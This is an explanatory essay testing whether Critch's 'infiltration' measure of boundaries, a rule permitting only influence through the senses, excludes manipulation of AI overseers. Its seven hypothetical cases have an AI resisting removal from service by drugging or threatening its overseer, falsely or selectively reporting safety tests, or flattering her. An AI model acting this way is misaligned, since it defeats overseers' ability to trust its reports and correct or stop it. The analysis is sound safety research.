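# Defining coercion and manipulation: why a rule about the senses does not exclude undue persuasion

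## What are coercion, manipulation and fair persuasion?

Coercion, manipulation and fair persuasion are ways one party changes what another believes or does. Coercion uses force or threats, fair persuasion gives reasons, and much of what lies between is usually called manipulation. The distinctions matter in medicine, law and politics because most people think a coerced or manipulated person has not really consented. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently begun to study these distinctions too, since chatbots and other AI systems now influence people's decisions in conversation.

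The sensory-channel rule is one way to protect a mind from improper influence. It permits any influence that arrives through the senses and prohibits all others, such as secret drugging and electrical stimulation of the brain. Whether it prohibits enough depends on what coercion and manipulation are.

### Four terms in ordinary use

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The standard example is a robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint. The victim could refuse, but nobody could expect them to. Coercion, then, is getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves them no acceptable alternative. In everyday speech, people use the word much more broadly, for peer pressure, advertising and upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets those uses aside,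 along with wheedling and emotional manipulation, and notes that philosophers still disagree about what the narrower sense includes.

Fair persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving true, relevant reasons that the person can weigh. A pharmacist persuades fairly when she tells a customer that two medicines react badly together and shows him the leaflet. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call nearly the same thing "rational persuasion" and define it as persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They use "persuasion" alone as a broader term that includes manipulation. "Fair" describes how the mind changed, so fair persuasion can still lead to a false belief or a bad result. In one example from the paper, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal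 and has no way of knowing that the child may be allergic to an ingredient.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, charm her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. The guilt trip is probably the most familiar of these, as when a father tells his grown daughter that, after all he has done for her, she can hardly spend the holiday elsewhere. Most people would call this manipulation, and it is neither coercion nor fair persuasion.

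Philosophers agree on little beyond that. Some hold that manipulation bypasses reason, others that it is a kind of trickery or a kind of pressure, and a minority doubt that it has a definition. It also can't simply be defined as all influence that is neither coercion nor fair persuasion. Dressing well for a job interview gives the interviewer little rational basis for judging the candidate, yet it would be odd to call it manipulative. Real conversations also mix the types. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client about his body.

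Undue influence is a legal term for pressure or abuse of trust that makes a decision not truly the person's own. A typical case would be a live-in carer who keeps visitors away from a frail man and presses him until he leaves her the house. The California Welfare and Institutions Code defines it as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. The American Bar Association and the American Psychological Association defined it in 2008 as deception, force or coercion that destroys a person's free agency, according to San Diego State University's *Legal Definitions of Undue Influence*. A carer who never lied to or threatened anyone might meet only the California definition. Outside the law, people use the phrase more loosely for any improper influence on a decision.

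### Why anyone would want a formal definition

In private life, people judge a case like that of the father and the daughter without definitions, because they know the people involved. A court has to judge strangers and give reasons that will also hold for the next case. California's Probate Code, which governs wills and similar matters, used the term "undue influence" without defining it. *Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010) explains that this gap led the Superior Court in San Francisco to begin studying the subject in 2009. *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, reports that courts often ask mental health professionals, as expert witnesses, for an opinion on undue influence, although the term has had no clear meaning and the literature gives them contradictory advice. The article credits California's later statute with making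 the concept clearer.

Rules for a machine must be worded more explicitly than rules for a judge, because a judge can extend a vague phrase to cover a new trick in the spirit of the law. A program that screens an AI system's messages can apply only the criteria its designers gave it or those it learned from their examples.

The need grows when the influencer is a capable optimiser, a process that searches possible actions for those that score highest on some measure. Such a process is likely to find high-scoring actions that the wording of a rule fails to prohibit. Suppose that engineers train an AI system to win approval for its work, and penalise it for every false statement. The penalty does not cover misleading selections of true statements. If such selections win more approvals, training will favour them, even though no engineer wanted that result.

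Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), discuss a possible example in recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts a person sees. A recommender scores better when it predicts its users well, which it can do by learning their tastes or by shifting those tastes towards something easier to predict. Users with extreme views may be easier to predict. But Burtell and Woodside say it is unclear whether this happens in practice, and the study they cite used simulated users, whose preferences changed differently under a recommender than they would have naturally. In this example, the reason to take loopholes seriously therefore comes more from how optimisation works than from observation.

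Definitions written with human manipulators in mind may also fit machines badly, because many of them assume an intention to influence. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether the chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. Over many conversations he became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended. Burtell and Woodside therefore leave intention out and define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs.

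### Rules about the route and tests of the content

The sensory-channel rule depends only on the route by which an influence reached the person. A content-based test depends on what the influencer communicates, how it works on the person, or why the influencer sends it.

A rule that allows influence only through the senses restricts the route by which influence reaches a person. Such a rule is much easier to apply than one about content, because nobody has to settle whether a statement is true, whether it is relevant or what the speaker intended. Theories of manipulation disagree on exactly these matters. The rule's weakness is that manipulative statements can also reach a person through the senses.

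### Seven cases

Any proposed definition needs to be tested against examples. In each of the seven below, an overseer (a person who judges an AI system's work and may approve, correct or stop it) must decide whether an AI system stays in service, and something the system does sways the decision.

1. The system arranges for someone to put a drug in the overseer's coffee in secret. The drug makes the overseer more compliant.
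2. The system threatens to publish the overseer's private data unless it stays in service.
3. The system reports that it passed a safety test which it in fact failed.
4. The system took forty tests and failed ten. It reports twenty of the passes, each one accurately, and arranges them so as to suggest a clean record.
5. For weeks the system praises the overseer's judgement and wit, until the overseer no longer wants to find fault with it.
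6. The system gives a complete and honest report, with the failures included.
7. The overseer, tired and facing a long file, asks the system to order a stimulant. It does so, and the overseer reads the file with more attention.

By common sense, the first five influences are improper and the last two are not. Case 2 is coercion. Case 3 is deception, which El-Sayed and colleagues treat as a form of manipulation. Case 6 is fair persuasion. Case 7 is hardly persuasion, because the tablet gives the overseer no reason to believe anything. It is acceptable because the overseer asked for the tablet and knew what it was, neither of which is true in case 1.

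Cases 4 and 5 are less clear-cut because each resembles something innocent. Every report leaves something out, so case 4 can be hard to distinguish from ordinary summarising. Surgeons face the same difficulty when they tell patients either that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% fatality rate; some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. Some writers argue that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative, since a speaker has to frame the facts somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that this does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the fact that every report is selective does not excuse a selection that the system made in order to mislead.

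Case 5 is close to friendliness, and every compliment in it may be true. On the ordinary view, it is improper because the compliments accumulate and because of how the system uses them. Burtell and Woodside say that long one-to-one contact builds familiarity and trust, which a system can then use to steer the person. They cite Xiaoice, a companion chatbot designed to keep conversations going, which averaged 23 conversational turns per session, compared with nine for text conversations between people. These figures come from an in-house study and measure the length of conversations, not how far anyone changed their minds, but they do show that the weeks of contact in case 5 are realistic.

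A theory has to account for these verdicts, none of which comes from a theory. A definition under which case 3 was acceptable or case 6 was wrong would be hard to take seriously.

### Causal diagrams and bits

Formal versions of the sensory-channel rule rely on two tools, causal diagrams and a measure of information. A causal diagram consists of variables, which are quantities or conditions that can take different values, and arrows that show which variables depend on which. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second even with every other variable in the diagram held fixed.

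The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, which three equations describe:

gas level = gas connected × gas knob

flame = gas level × igniter

meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The diagram has arrows from the knob to the gas level, from the gas level to the flame, and from the flame to the meat. The meat comes out well done when the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed, the meat is on and the knob is at 3.

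Suppose someone intervenes from outside to set the flame to 1, whatever the gas level. In the diagram, this erases the arrows that point into the flame and leaves the rest alone. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3. Effects travel only forward along the arrows, which distinguishes a causal diagram from a list of correlations.

The overseer's situation has a similar structure. A chain of arrows runs from the test outcome to the report, then to the overseer's belief, and then to the decision. In case 3 the system sets the report to "passed" regardless of the outcome, which cuts the first arrow. In case 1 the chain stays intact, but the drug adds an arrow that reaches the overseer's mind without passing through the report.

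The second tool measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. One variable carries information about another if learning its value changes the probabilities of the other's values. The unit is the bit, a word that Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948, reprinted 1957) credits to J. W. Tukey. One bit is what a person gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely, and a switch with two stable positions can store exactly that much. For two variables X and Y, the amount that each carries about the other, their mutual information, is

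I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables had nothing to do with each other. For unrelated variables the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so the total is zero bits.

Suppose that an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a report calls it one or the other. The information in the report then depends on how often the report is right, whichever the truth is:

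| How often the report is right | Information about the system's safety |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
| Nine times in ten | about 0.53 bits |
| Half the time | 0 bits |
| Never | 1 bit |

The last row is correct. A report that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, for a reader who knows to reverse it. A reader who trusts it goes wrong every time, but the number of bits is the same because mutual information measures dependence, not whether a message is honest.

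The measure also works when some facts are already known. Suppose the coffee contains a tasteless drug on half of all days, chosen at random, and that after reading a particular report the overseer always keeps the system in service when drugged and always withdraws it when sober. Someone who already knows what the report said can still gain one bit of information about the decision by finding out whether the coffee was drugged. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* uses this kind of remaining information to measure how far a living system's boundary has failed. It counts information about the outside world that reaches the inside of the system without going through the system's perceptions.

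## What would it mean to allow influence only through the senses?

Legal scholars distinguished influence through the senses from influence that bypasses them before Critch proposed a way to measure the second kind. They made the distinction in words, to argue about what the law should forbid. They also gave reasons for treating the senses as special, which Critch mostly takes for granted in his formal version.

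### Direct and indirect interventions

The law protects bodies more thoroughly than minds. In "Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity", Douglas and Forsberg (2021) imagine an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a little sterile salt water. The injection wrongs the sleeper even though it has no noticeable effect, and a right to bodily integrity would explain why. In "Crimes Against Minds", Bublitz and Merkel (2014) argue for a similar right over the mind. They find it strange that cutting another person's hair can be a crime while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. Their right to mental self-determination would include freedom from severe interference with the mind by the state or anyone else.

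Such a right cannot cover every influence, or ordinary conversation would infringe it. Bublitz and Merkel therefore distinguish direct interventions in the brain from indirect ones. Bublitz's chapter *Why Means Matter* describes indirect interventions as stimuli that people perceive through their external senses, and direct ones as biological or physiological. An implanted electrode that lifts an overseer's mood is a direct intervention, while good news is an indirect one, even if it lifts the overseer's mood just as much.

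Good news and the current from an electrode both change the brain, and a scan might show much the same result in both cases. But they differ in how they produce the change. The news has to be heard and understood before it can cheer anyone up, and the current does not. Bublitz and Merkel point out that one could describe this difference in purely physical terms, so accepting it doesn't require believing that the mind is separate from the brain. Bublitz also doesn't rely on the idea that talking is natural and electrodes are not.

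One reason Bublitz and Merkel give for treating direct interventions more strictly is that existing law could miss them. They imagine tools that change people's desires and beliefs without pain, bodily harm or long indoctrination, and think it obvious that governments must not use them freely. A ban on assault or torture might not cover such tools, so they infer that people have a right that does. Douglas and Forsberg think this inference is too quick. Perhaps governments should stay out of people's minds simply because intervening would usually do more harm than good, in which case no special right is needed.

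Douglas and Forsberg offer two cases which suggest that influencing someone's mind can be wrong for reasons other than harm. A barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a customer's coffee because he looks a little down. Another secretly gives a wheezy customer a mild asthma drug. Both drugs help, wear off within hours, and enter the body in the same way. Douglas and Forsberg judge giving the antidepressant to be worse, or at least wrong in a different way, which a duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain. They leave open whether the law should recognise such a duty.

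Another reason for such a rule is that a person can assess what she is told. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defends a right against actions that change a person's mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. Suppose an overseer has good evidence that an AI system is unsafe. She can weigh a reassuring report against that evidence, check it, or disbelieve it. A sedative in her coffee would reassure her however strong the evidence was. Douglas therefore considers brain interventions without consent the most obvious breach of the right.

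A ban on secretly altering a stranger's brain also takes away very little freedom, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need to do it. A comparable ban on indirect influence would cover sermons, election campaigns and most advice.

Bublitz and Merkel's examples include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant, an implanted electrode that covertly modulates brain activity, and an online shop that shows its customers subliminal images. The shop's images enter through the eyes, but the customers do not notice them. A rule about the senses therefore needs careful wording. It would exclude these images if it permitted only what people consciously perceive, but would allow them if it permitted whatever reaches the sense organs.

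### Dividing the world into four parts

Critch's definition uses the sense organs and not conscious notice. It applies to any living system, from a cell to a country, and *«Boundaries», Part 3a* treats the world as a series of complete states, each of which depends only on the one before, possibly with some chance involved. Every state divides into four parts. For an overseer at a desk they might look like this:

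| Part | Critch's name for it | Examples for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| E | environment | the AI system, the screen, the coffee |
| P | passive boundary, or perceptions | light on the retina, sound at the eardrum |
| A | active boundary, or actions | speech, keystrokes |
| V | viscera, or the inside | thoughts, memories, moods |

The arrows of the causal diagram run from each moment to the next, and the missing arrows define the boundary. No arrow runs from the environment (E) to the overseer's thoughts (V) or actions (A), so the environment can change them only by first changing her perceptions (P). No arrow runs from V to E or P either, so her thoughts can change the world only through her actions.

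The perceptions and actions together then form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Someone who knew exactly what the overseer was perceiving and doing would learn nothing more about her thoughts by studying the room. Critch calls his version "directed" because it has separate channels for incoming and outgoing influence, and "approximate" because no real boundary is perfect.

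Infiltration measures how imperfect the boundary is on the way in. With I for mutual information, as before, the definition is

Infil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

The vertical bar means "given". The expression measures how much the environment at one moment reveals about the overseer's thoughts and actions at the next, beyond what her present thoughts, actions and perceptions already show. The symbol φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and Agg is some way of combining the values for each moment into one number, such as an average or a maximum. A similar formula for exfiltration, such as mind-reading, measures how much the overseer's thoughts reveal about her next perceptions and surroundings beyond what her actions, her perceptions and the environment already show.

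A decision rule, as Critch defines it, takes a system's present thoughts, actions and perceptions and returns probabilities for its next thoughts and actions. The environment itself is not an input. Such a rule can describe the overseer perfectly only if infiltration is zero, because otherwise something outside her also helps determine what she does. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the everyday idea that a decision was her own.

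Scott Garrabrant, whose own theory of agents resembles Critch's, objected that some features of a boundary may belong to both the perceptions and the actions, or to neither. An overseer's gaze is a plausible example, since she chooses where to look and the room determines what she sees. Critch answered that one could calculate how much the inside and the outside each control a feature and assign it to the side with more control. Garrabrant found this interesting but too approximate.

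### A coin-flip model

To see how the formula works, suppose a fair coin flip determines whether an AI system wants the overseer to answer yes or no to a request. A device in her brain makes her give the answer the system wants. Whichever way the coin lands, she perceives the same blank wall, and her earlier thoughts and actions are the same.

Since V, A and P never vary at the start, knowing them gives no clue to the answer, and only two combinations of wish and answer can occur: yes with yes, and no with no. Each has a probability of 1/2. If wish and answer were unrelated, each combination would have a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Infiltration is therefore

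½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = ½ + ½ = 1 bit

The overseer's answer contains one yes-or-no choice, or 1 bit, and all of it comes from the AI system. A decision rule cannot take the coin into account, so it can do no better than give yes and no equal chances, even though the device has already determined the answer. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures of error that Critch suggests, compares the rule's probabilities with the true ones. For this rule it is also exactly 1 bit.

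Small changes to the arrangement give different results:

| Arrangement | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| The device copies the AI system's wish | 1 bit |
| The device forces a yes every time | 0 bits |
| The device copies the wish, and a lamp shows the overseer the wish beforehand | 0 bits |
| There is no device; the system displays its wish and the overseer chooses to follow it | 0 bits |

The sensory-channel rule is meant to permit the case in the last row, although a lie on the screen would also score zero. The two rows above it are a bigger problem for the formula, because the device is still operating in both.

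A device that forces a yes every time scores zero because mutual information depends on variation. If the answer never varies, nothing in the environment can help to predict it. The score becomes positive if φ includes histories in which the device is absent and the overseer says no. But then someone has to decide which histories to include and how likely each one is, and the amount of infiltration depends on that choice. An alternative is to go back to the causal diagram and intervene, which would mean switching the device off and seeing whether the answer changes.

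The lamp adds the coin flip to the overseer's perceptions, so the environment carries no further information about her answer. Yet the device would set that answer whether or not she looked at the lamp, and the forbidden arrow from E to A is still there. By the same arithmetic, infiltration might be low even if someone held an overseer down and injected her while she could see the syringe. A positive score proves that the environment has bypassed the senses, but it can also do so when the score is zero. The rule in words is stricter than the formula because it forbids the device in every row where there is one.

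### From living systems to a rule for AI

Critch's post defines a boundary, and Chris Lakin turned that definition into a prohibition. His *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines boundary violations as "infiltration across human Markov blankets". Shining a light at a person doesn't bypass the boundary, because the light activates the eyes, which then inform the brain. Lakin adds that people work to keep influences from bypassing the boundary. They want to take in information and then decide for themselves what to do with it. An earlier version of the article hypothesized that most, and perhaps all, active harm from AI consists in forcibly breaching the causal separation between people and their environment. Its examples were murder, which violates a physical boundary, and mind control, which violates an informational one.

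Lakin has also suggested that manipulation itself could be defined in this way. He objected to defining it as intentional and covert influence because almost anything can appeal to the biases of the wrong person, so what counts as covert depends on the individual and on social norms. A definition based on infiltration would not vary with social norms, an advantage that is hard to achieve with content-based tests. But Lakin did not work through an example of manipulation in conversation, where the difficulty is greatest.

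David "davidad" Dalrymple wanted to use the idea in a larger plan, his 2022 Open Agency Architecture. It would isolate very capable AI systems and accept from them only plans for limited tasks that people could verify as safe. Verification requires a written standard, and a complete account of human values is too much to write down. Dalrymple hoped that a short list of features would make catastrophe unlikely, and he expected boundaries to supply much of that list. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), also by Lakin, quotes his preferred aim: "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings".

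The plan is deliberately modest. According to a summary in the compilation, it would probably not stop people dying of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the Markov blanket, but it could cover violence and pandemics. Dalrymple wanted a minimum standard that a machine could check, and such a standard can be useful even if it permits some things a decent person would never do.

Critch's own standard for how an AI should treat its overseers rules out more than infiltration. In the next part of his series, excerpted in the compilation, he writes that an AI system should not diminish a person's ability to decide on corrections by "messing with the human's perceptions, actions, or viscera (thoughts)". A false test report interferes with perceptions without any infiltration, so Critch would presumably object to it for a reason that his formula leaves out.

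### Leaks and moving agents

Every real boundary leaks. Lakin gives the example of viruses in the air, which can affect people in ways they cannot control or prevent. Another example is a stuffy room that makes the overseer drowsy before she notices it. The whole world, including the AI system, would therefore violate a rule of zero infiltration at every moment. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) proposes tolerating leaks up to a small amount of mutual information, ε. The post also says that boundaries must leak, since an agent could not otherwise learn or communicate. This is true of a sealed blanket, but in Critch's directed blanket, whatever the overseer learns by looking and listening arrives through P and does not count as a leak.

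A tolerance helps only if the amount of leakage is a meaningful number, and in some models it is not. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) shows that in a wide class of systems where two variables exactly determine a third, the conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite. This is roughly because a quantity such as temperature contains unlimited information if it has unlimited decimal places. If a room's temperature had a tiny but exact effect on the overseer's pulse, her pulse could reveal every decimal place of that temperature, and the leak would count as infinite even though it did not affect her judgement. Random noise or rounding makes the leak finite, but its size then depends partly on how much noise or rounding the modeller uses, so a value of ε that is safe in one model could be far too strict or too lax in another.

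A tolerable leak can still be harmful, because one bit is enough to decide whether an AI system stays in service. A flickering light might leak many more bits into the overseer's brain without changing any decision. A rule about AI systems could reasonably count only what comes from the system, and perhaps only what affects the decision, but Critch's formula covers the entire environment and everything inside the person.

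The researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is ordinarily a fixed set of variables in a model. If those variables describe what is present at each point in a field, then a blanket around a grasshopper has to be a fixed set of places. But a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees, so no fixed set of places will always contain the whole grasshopper and nothing else. The same is true of an overseer who may or may not get up from her desk.

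The usual reply is to choose variables that move with the animal, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, which can serve as a variable wherever the grasshopper is. Demski accepted that his argument had assumed too narrow a notion of a blanket and marked his post as no longer endorsed, and Lakin removed a summary of it from his own article. But whoever defines "the temperature of the grasshopper's skin" must already know what a grasshopper is, whereas part of the appeal of Markov blankets was that a program might use them to find living things in raw physical data. The new variables also come without the causal arrows that Critch's definition needs to tell perceptions from actions.

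For a rule about overseers, this is a smaller problem than it sounds, because engineers can tell the program that people exist and roughly where their eyes and ears are. Finding the boundary automatically is still only a hope. Lakin suggests causal discovery, which uses data and experiments to work out which variables affect which. He recalls asking a researcher in that area whether it could pick out agents in the real world and getting an answer something like "yeah possibly".

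### Crossings that the person permits

Some boundary crossings are welcome. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material passes straight from one interior to the other, but Critch does not regard this as a violation if Alex's actions leave Bailey's decision rule working and that rule then opens the membrane. He objects to crossings that override the rule.

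Surgery is the standard human example of influence that bypasses the senses, since an anaesthetised patient perceives nothing the surgeon does. A commenter on Lakin's compilation used the case to argue that intruding on someone's boundary can be the ethical thing to do. Lakin replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, though he added that consent does not excuse every violation. The commenter also described the reverse case, in which an AI system runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, then stops. Everyone dies, although the system has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin thought that a broken promise might count as a kind of theft, which would make the shutdown a violation, but this extends the idea of a violation well beyond what infiltration can measure.

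A sensory-channel rule with no exception for consent would prohibit both the drugged coffee of case 1 and the requested stimulant of case 7, since both drugs act on the brain directly. With the exception, the rule prohibits the coffee and allows the stimulant, as most people would, but applying it requires judging what the overseer agreed to and what she knew at the time. If the system had told her that a sedative was a stimulant, she would still have asked for it.

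## Why does that rule let undue persuasion through?

In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin suggests that people are not being manipulated if their mental boundary stays intact, as measured by infiltration. He also says that intact boundaries are probably not all there is to safety, and asks readers for examples of harm that leaves the boundary intact. A small change to the coin-flip model gives one such example.

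### From a device to a message

In the original model, a device in the overseer's brain made her give whichever answer the AI system chose. Suppose that engineers remove the device, and the system instead sends her a message with its chosen answer, "yes" or "no", which she always obeys. She may obey because she trusts the system completely or because she is afraid of it, but the model doesn't include her reason.

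| Moment | The system's wish | What the overseer perceives | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes or no, depending on the coin | A blank wall | None yet |
| 2 | Unchanged | The message, which matches the wish | None yet |
| 3 | Unchanged | The message | Matches the message |

Between moments 1 and 2, her thoughts and actions stay the same however the coin lands, so knowing the wish does not help predict them, and infiltration is zero. Between moments 2 and 3, she answers. Anyone who knows what she perceived at moment 2 knows the message and can predict her answer, so also knowing the wish would not improve the prediction, and infiltration is zero at this step too.

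Yet the system controls her answer as fully as it did with the device:

| | Device | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Information that her answer carries about the wish | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Effect on her answer of turning the coin over at the start | Reverses it | Reverses it |
| Infiltration | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The example also works when her obedience is imperfect. If she obeys nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite, her answer and the wish share about 0.53 bits of information. Infiltration is still zero, as long as nothing in the environment determines when she disobeys.

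### A proof for every message

The same holds for any message. Write X for the overseer's next thoughts and actions, Z for her present thoughts, actions and perceptions, and E for the environment. Suppose that X depends only on Z and perhaps on some chance inside her. Then, for someone who already knows Z, learning E does not change the probabilities of X:

p(x | e, z) = p(x | z)

Infiltration at one moment is the average, over everything that might happen, of

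log₂ [ p(x, e | z) / ( p(x | z) p(e | z) ) ]

The top of the fraction equals p(x | e, z) p(e | z) by the rules of probability. Under the supposition, this is the same as p(x | z) p(e | z), which is the bottom of the fraction. The fraction is therefore always 1, so its logarithm is 0 and infiltration is 0.

The proof does not depend on what the overseer perceives. A forged test certificate and a valid mathematical proof both reach her as light on the retina, so both belong to her perceptions. Telling them apart requires comparing each message with the facts, which are part of the environment. Critch's formula takes the perceptions as given and measures only what the environment adds to them afterwards. In case 3, the system reports passing a test that it failed, so the mismatch between test and report exists before the overseer looks at the screen.

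The proof assumes that the overseer's boundary works perfectly for inputs, so nothing in this model bypasses the senses. A different measure of bypassing would therefore not help.

### The rule's verdicts on the seven cases

The sensory-channel rule in words does no better than the formula on messages, with or without an exception for consent.

| Case | Common sense | The rule alone | The rule with an exception for consent |
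|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret drug | Improper | Prohibits | Prohibits |
| 2. Threat | Improper | Permits | Permits |
| 3. False report | Improper | Permits | Permits |
| 4. Misleading selection | Improper | Permits | Permits |
| 5. Weeks of flattery | Improper | Permits | Permits |
| 6. Honest report | Acceptable | Permits | Permits |
| 7. Requested stimulant | Acceptable | Prohibits | Permits |

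The rule alone classifies cases 1 and 6 correctly, and adding the exception also gets case 7 right. The count means little, since a different list of cases would give a different score. But every influence the rule wrongly permits is a message, and messages are most of what an AI system sends to its overseer.

Prohibiting threats to cross a boundary, as well as actual crossings, would still not exclude case 2. That change would cover many threats, including a robber's threat to shoot, which the current rule misses when the victim hands over the wallet and is never shot. But in case 2 the system threatens to publish data that it already holds, and publishing it would do nothing to the inside of the overseer's head.

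Another possible repair is to require consent for messages too, but someone would then have to decide which messages the overseer's consent covers, and that depends on what the messages contain. She has agreed to read reports, for example, but presumably not false ones. A commenter under Lakin's post on safety predicted a similar difficulty for every definition of a boundary. A narrow definition leaves easy ways to hurt people without crossing the boundary. A very wide one, which might count a person's entire state as the boundary, makes crossings constant in ordinary life, and implied consent then has to separate the good ones from the bad. Another commenter fairly pointed out that nobody had proved this for every possible definition.

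### Sensory influences that bypass thought

Some sensory influences aren't really messages. For example, flashing light can trigger a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. The light enters through the eyes, as text does, but the person can't weigh, doubt or disagree with it. By the proof above, infiltration is zero, even though the flash affects the person more like an electric shock to the brain than like a report.

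Bublitz gives a less violent example in a comment on Focquaert and Schermer's *Moral Enhancement* (2015). One person watches psychedelic patterns on a large screen, and another swallows a drug that produces the same visions. The drug has to be digested and cross from the blood into the brain, whereas the patterns set off brain processes as soon as they reach the retina. Bublitz suspects that the screen is more direct in the ordinary sense of the word, which is why he instead distinguishes interventions by whether they act through the senses. That distinction is clear, but it puts the screen in the same category as a lecture.

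He still thinks that the route matters, because people have more control over some routes than over others. This seems right as a generalisation, but control also varies a great deal within the sensory route. She has plenty of control over how the honest report affects her and almost none over how the flashing light does. If control is the reason for the rule, that reason does not justify permitting the light.

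Focquaert and Schermer had suggested a different dividing line, between interventions that need effort from the person, such as talk therapy, and those that leave the person passive, such as deep brain stimulation. Bublitz replied that this line also fails to separate interventions that work through the senses from those that act directly on the brain. A film about refugees can change an audience's opinion of immigration with hardly any effort, while someone who has taken LSD may think hard about what the drug is doing. Focquaert and Schermer agreed that control matters, and said that it should include whether people undergo a change voluntarily and whether they endorse it beforehand and afterwards.

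An overseer who learned that a system had spent weeks flattering her would probably not endorse the result. But endorsement afterwards is an unreliable guide, because a thorough enough change in her would make her endorse the result too.

### The parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the idea that the route matters in itself. Under his parity principle, people must treat internal and external ways of changing a mind alike unless someone can identify an ethically relevant difference. In a talk defending the principle, Levy argued that an intervention's moral status depends on how it affects the person, not on the means. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, reported that he compared interventions with the same function and found few problems peculiar to the new ones.

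Levy uses the principle mainly to defend drugs and devices that improve the mind. *The presumption against direct manipulation* (Levy, 2010) examines the objections behind people's preference for traditional means. But the principle can also count against traditional means. Suppose a drug in the overseer's coffee is wrong because it leaves her unable to take bad news about the system seriously. If weeks of flattery leave her equally unable, then by parity the flattery is wrong for the same reason, even though it reached her through her ears.

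Bublitz and Merkel reply to Levy that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities and so produce mental states that people have less control over. This is a reason to treat most drugs differently from most conversations. It does not justify the sensory-channel rule, because it concerns how an influence works on a person, and some conversations also bypass those capacities. Levy and his critics disagree about how suspicious people should be of brain interventions, but neither side has given a reason to trust everything that comes through the senses.

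*Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) distinguishes two versions of the parity principle, rejects the first and substantially modifies the second. The first relies on the idea that a mind literally extends into things such as notebooks and electronic devices. The case against the sensory-channel rule does not need that idea, but it would be stronger if the idea were true. An AI system that secretly altered the overseer's notes would then be tampering with part of her mind, even though she would take in the altered notes by reading them.

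### How much does it help to close the other routes?

In computer security, a system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can feed something into it, and a side channel is a route that the designers overlooked. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* applied these terms to minds and wrote that knowing an attacker can reach a mind only through its attack surface "doesn't help very much". Similarly, a company that blocks every unofficial way into its network can still lose its files when an employee opens a malicious email attachment.

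The commenter's own remedy was to take in no input until one is ready for it, possibly for a very long time, because people do not understand their own minds well enough to rule out weaknesses. This might suit someone with no duties, but an overseer has to read what the AI system sends her. If nothing in a report could change her mind, she could not correct the system when it failed.

The rule helps a little more than "doesn't help very much" suggests. It prevents an overseer from being drugged without her knowledge, and it lets a colleague record and examine whatever reaches her from the AI system. This makes a content-based test easier to apply, but such a test is still needed.

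### Armstrong's kinds of hacking

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, has distinguished three things that people mean when they talk of an AI "hacking" a human. Armstrong (2017), in *Hacking humans*, lists them in order of how much of the person they affect:

- The AI convinces, tricks or forces someone to do a specific thing. An overseer approves one request that she should have refused.
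- The AI changes what someone values. The overseer comes to care more about keeping the system running than about whether it is safe.
- The AI overwhelms someone's independence, so that the person becomes a weak part of the AI. The overseer in the coin-flip model, who obeys every message, is close to this.

All three can be done with words alone, and infiltration is then zero. Armstrong distinguished them because a safety scheme may withstand some kinds of hacking and not others. He thought one scheme, which would use people as a channel for the truth, could resist the first two with reasonable precautions but remained vulnerable to the third.

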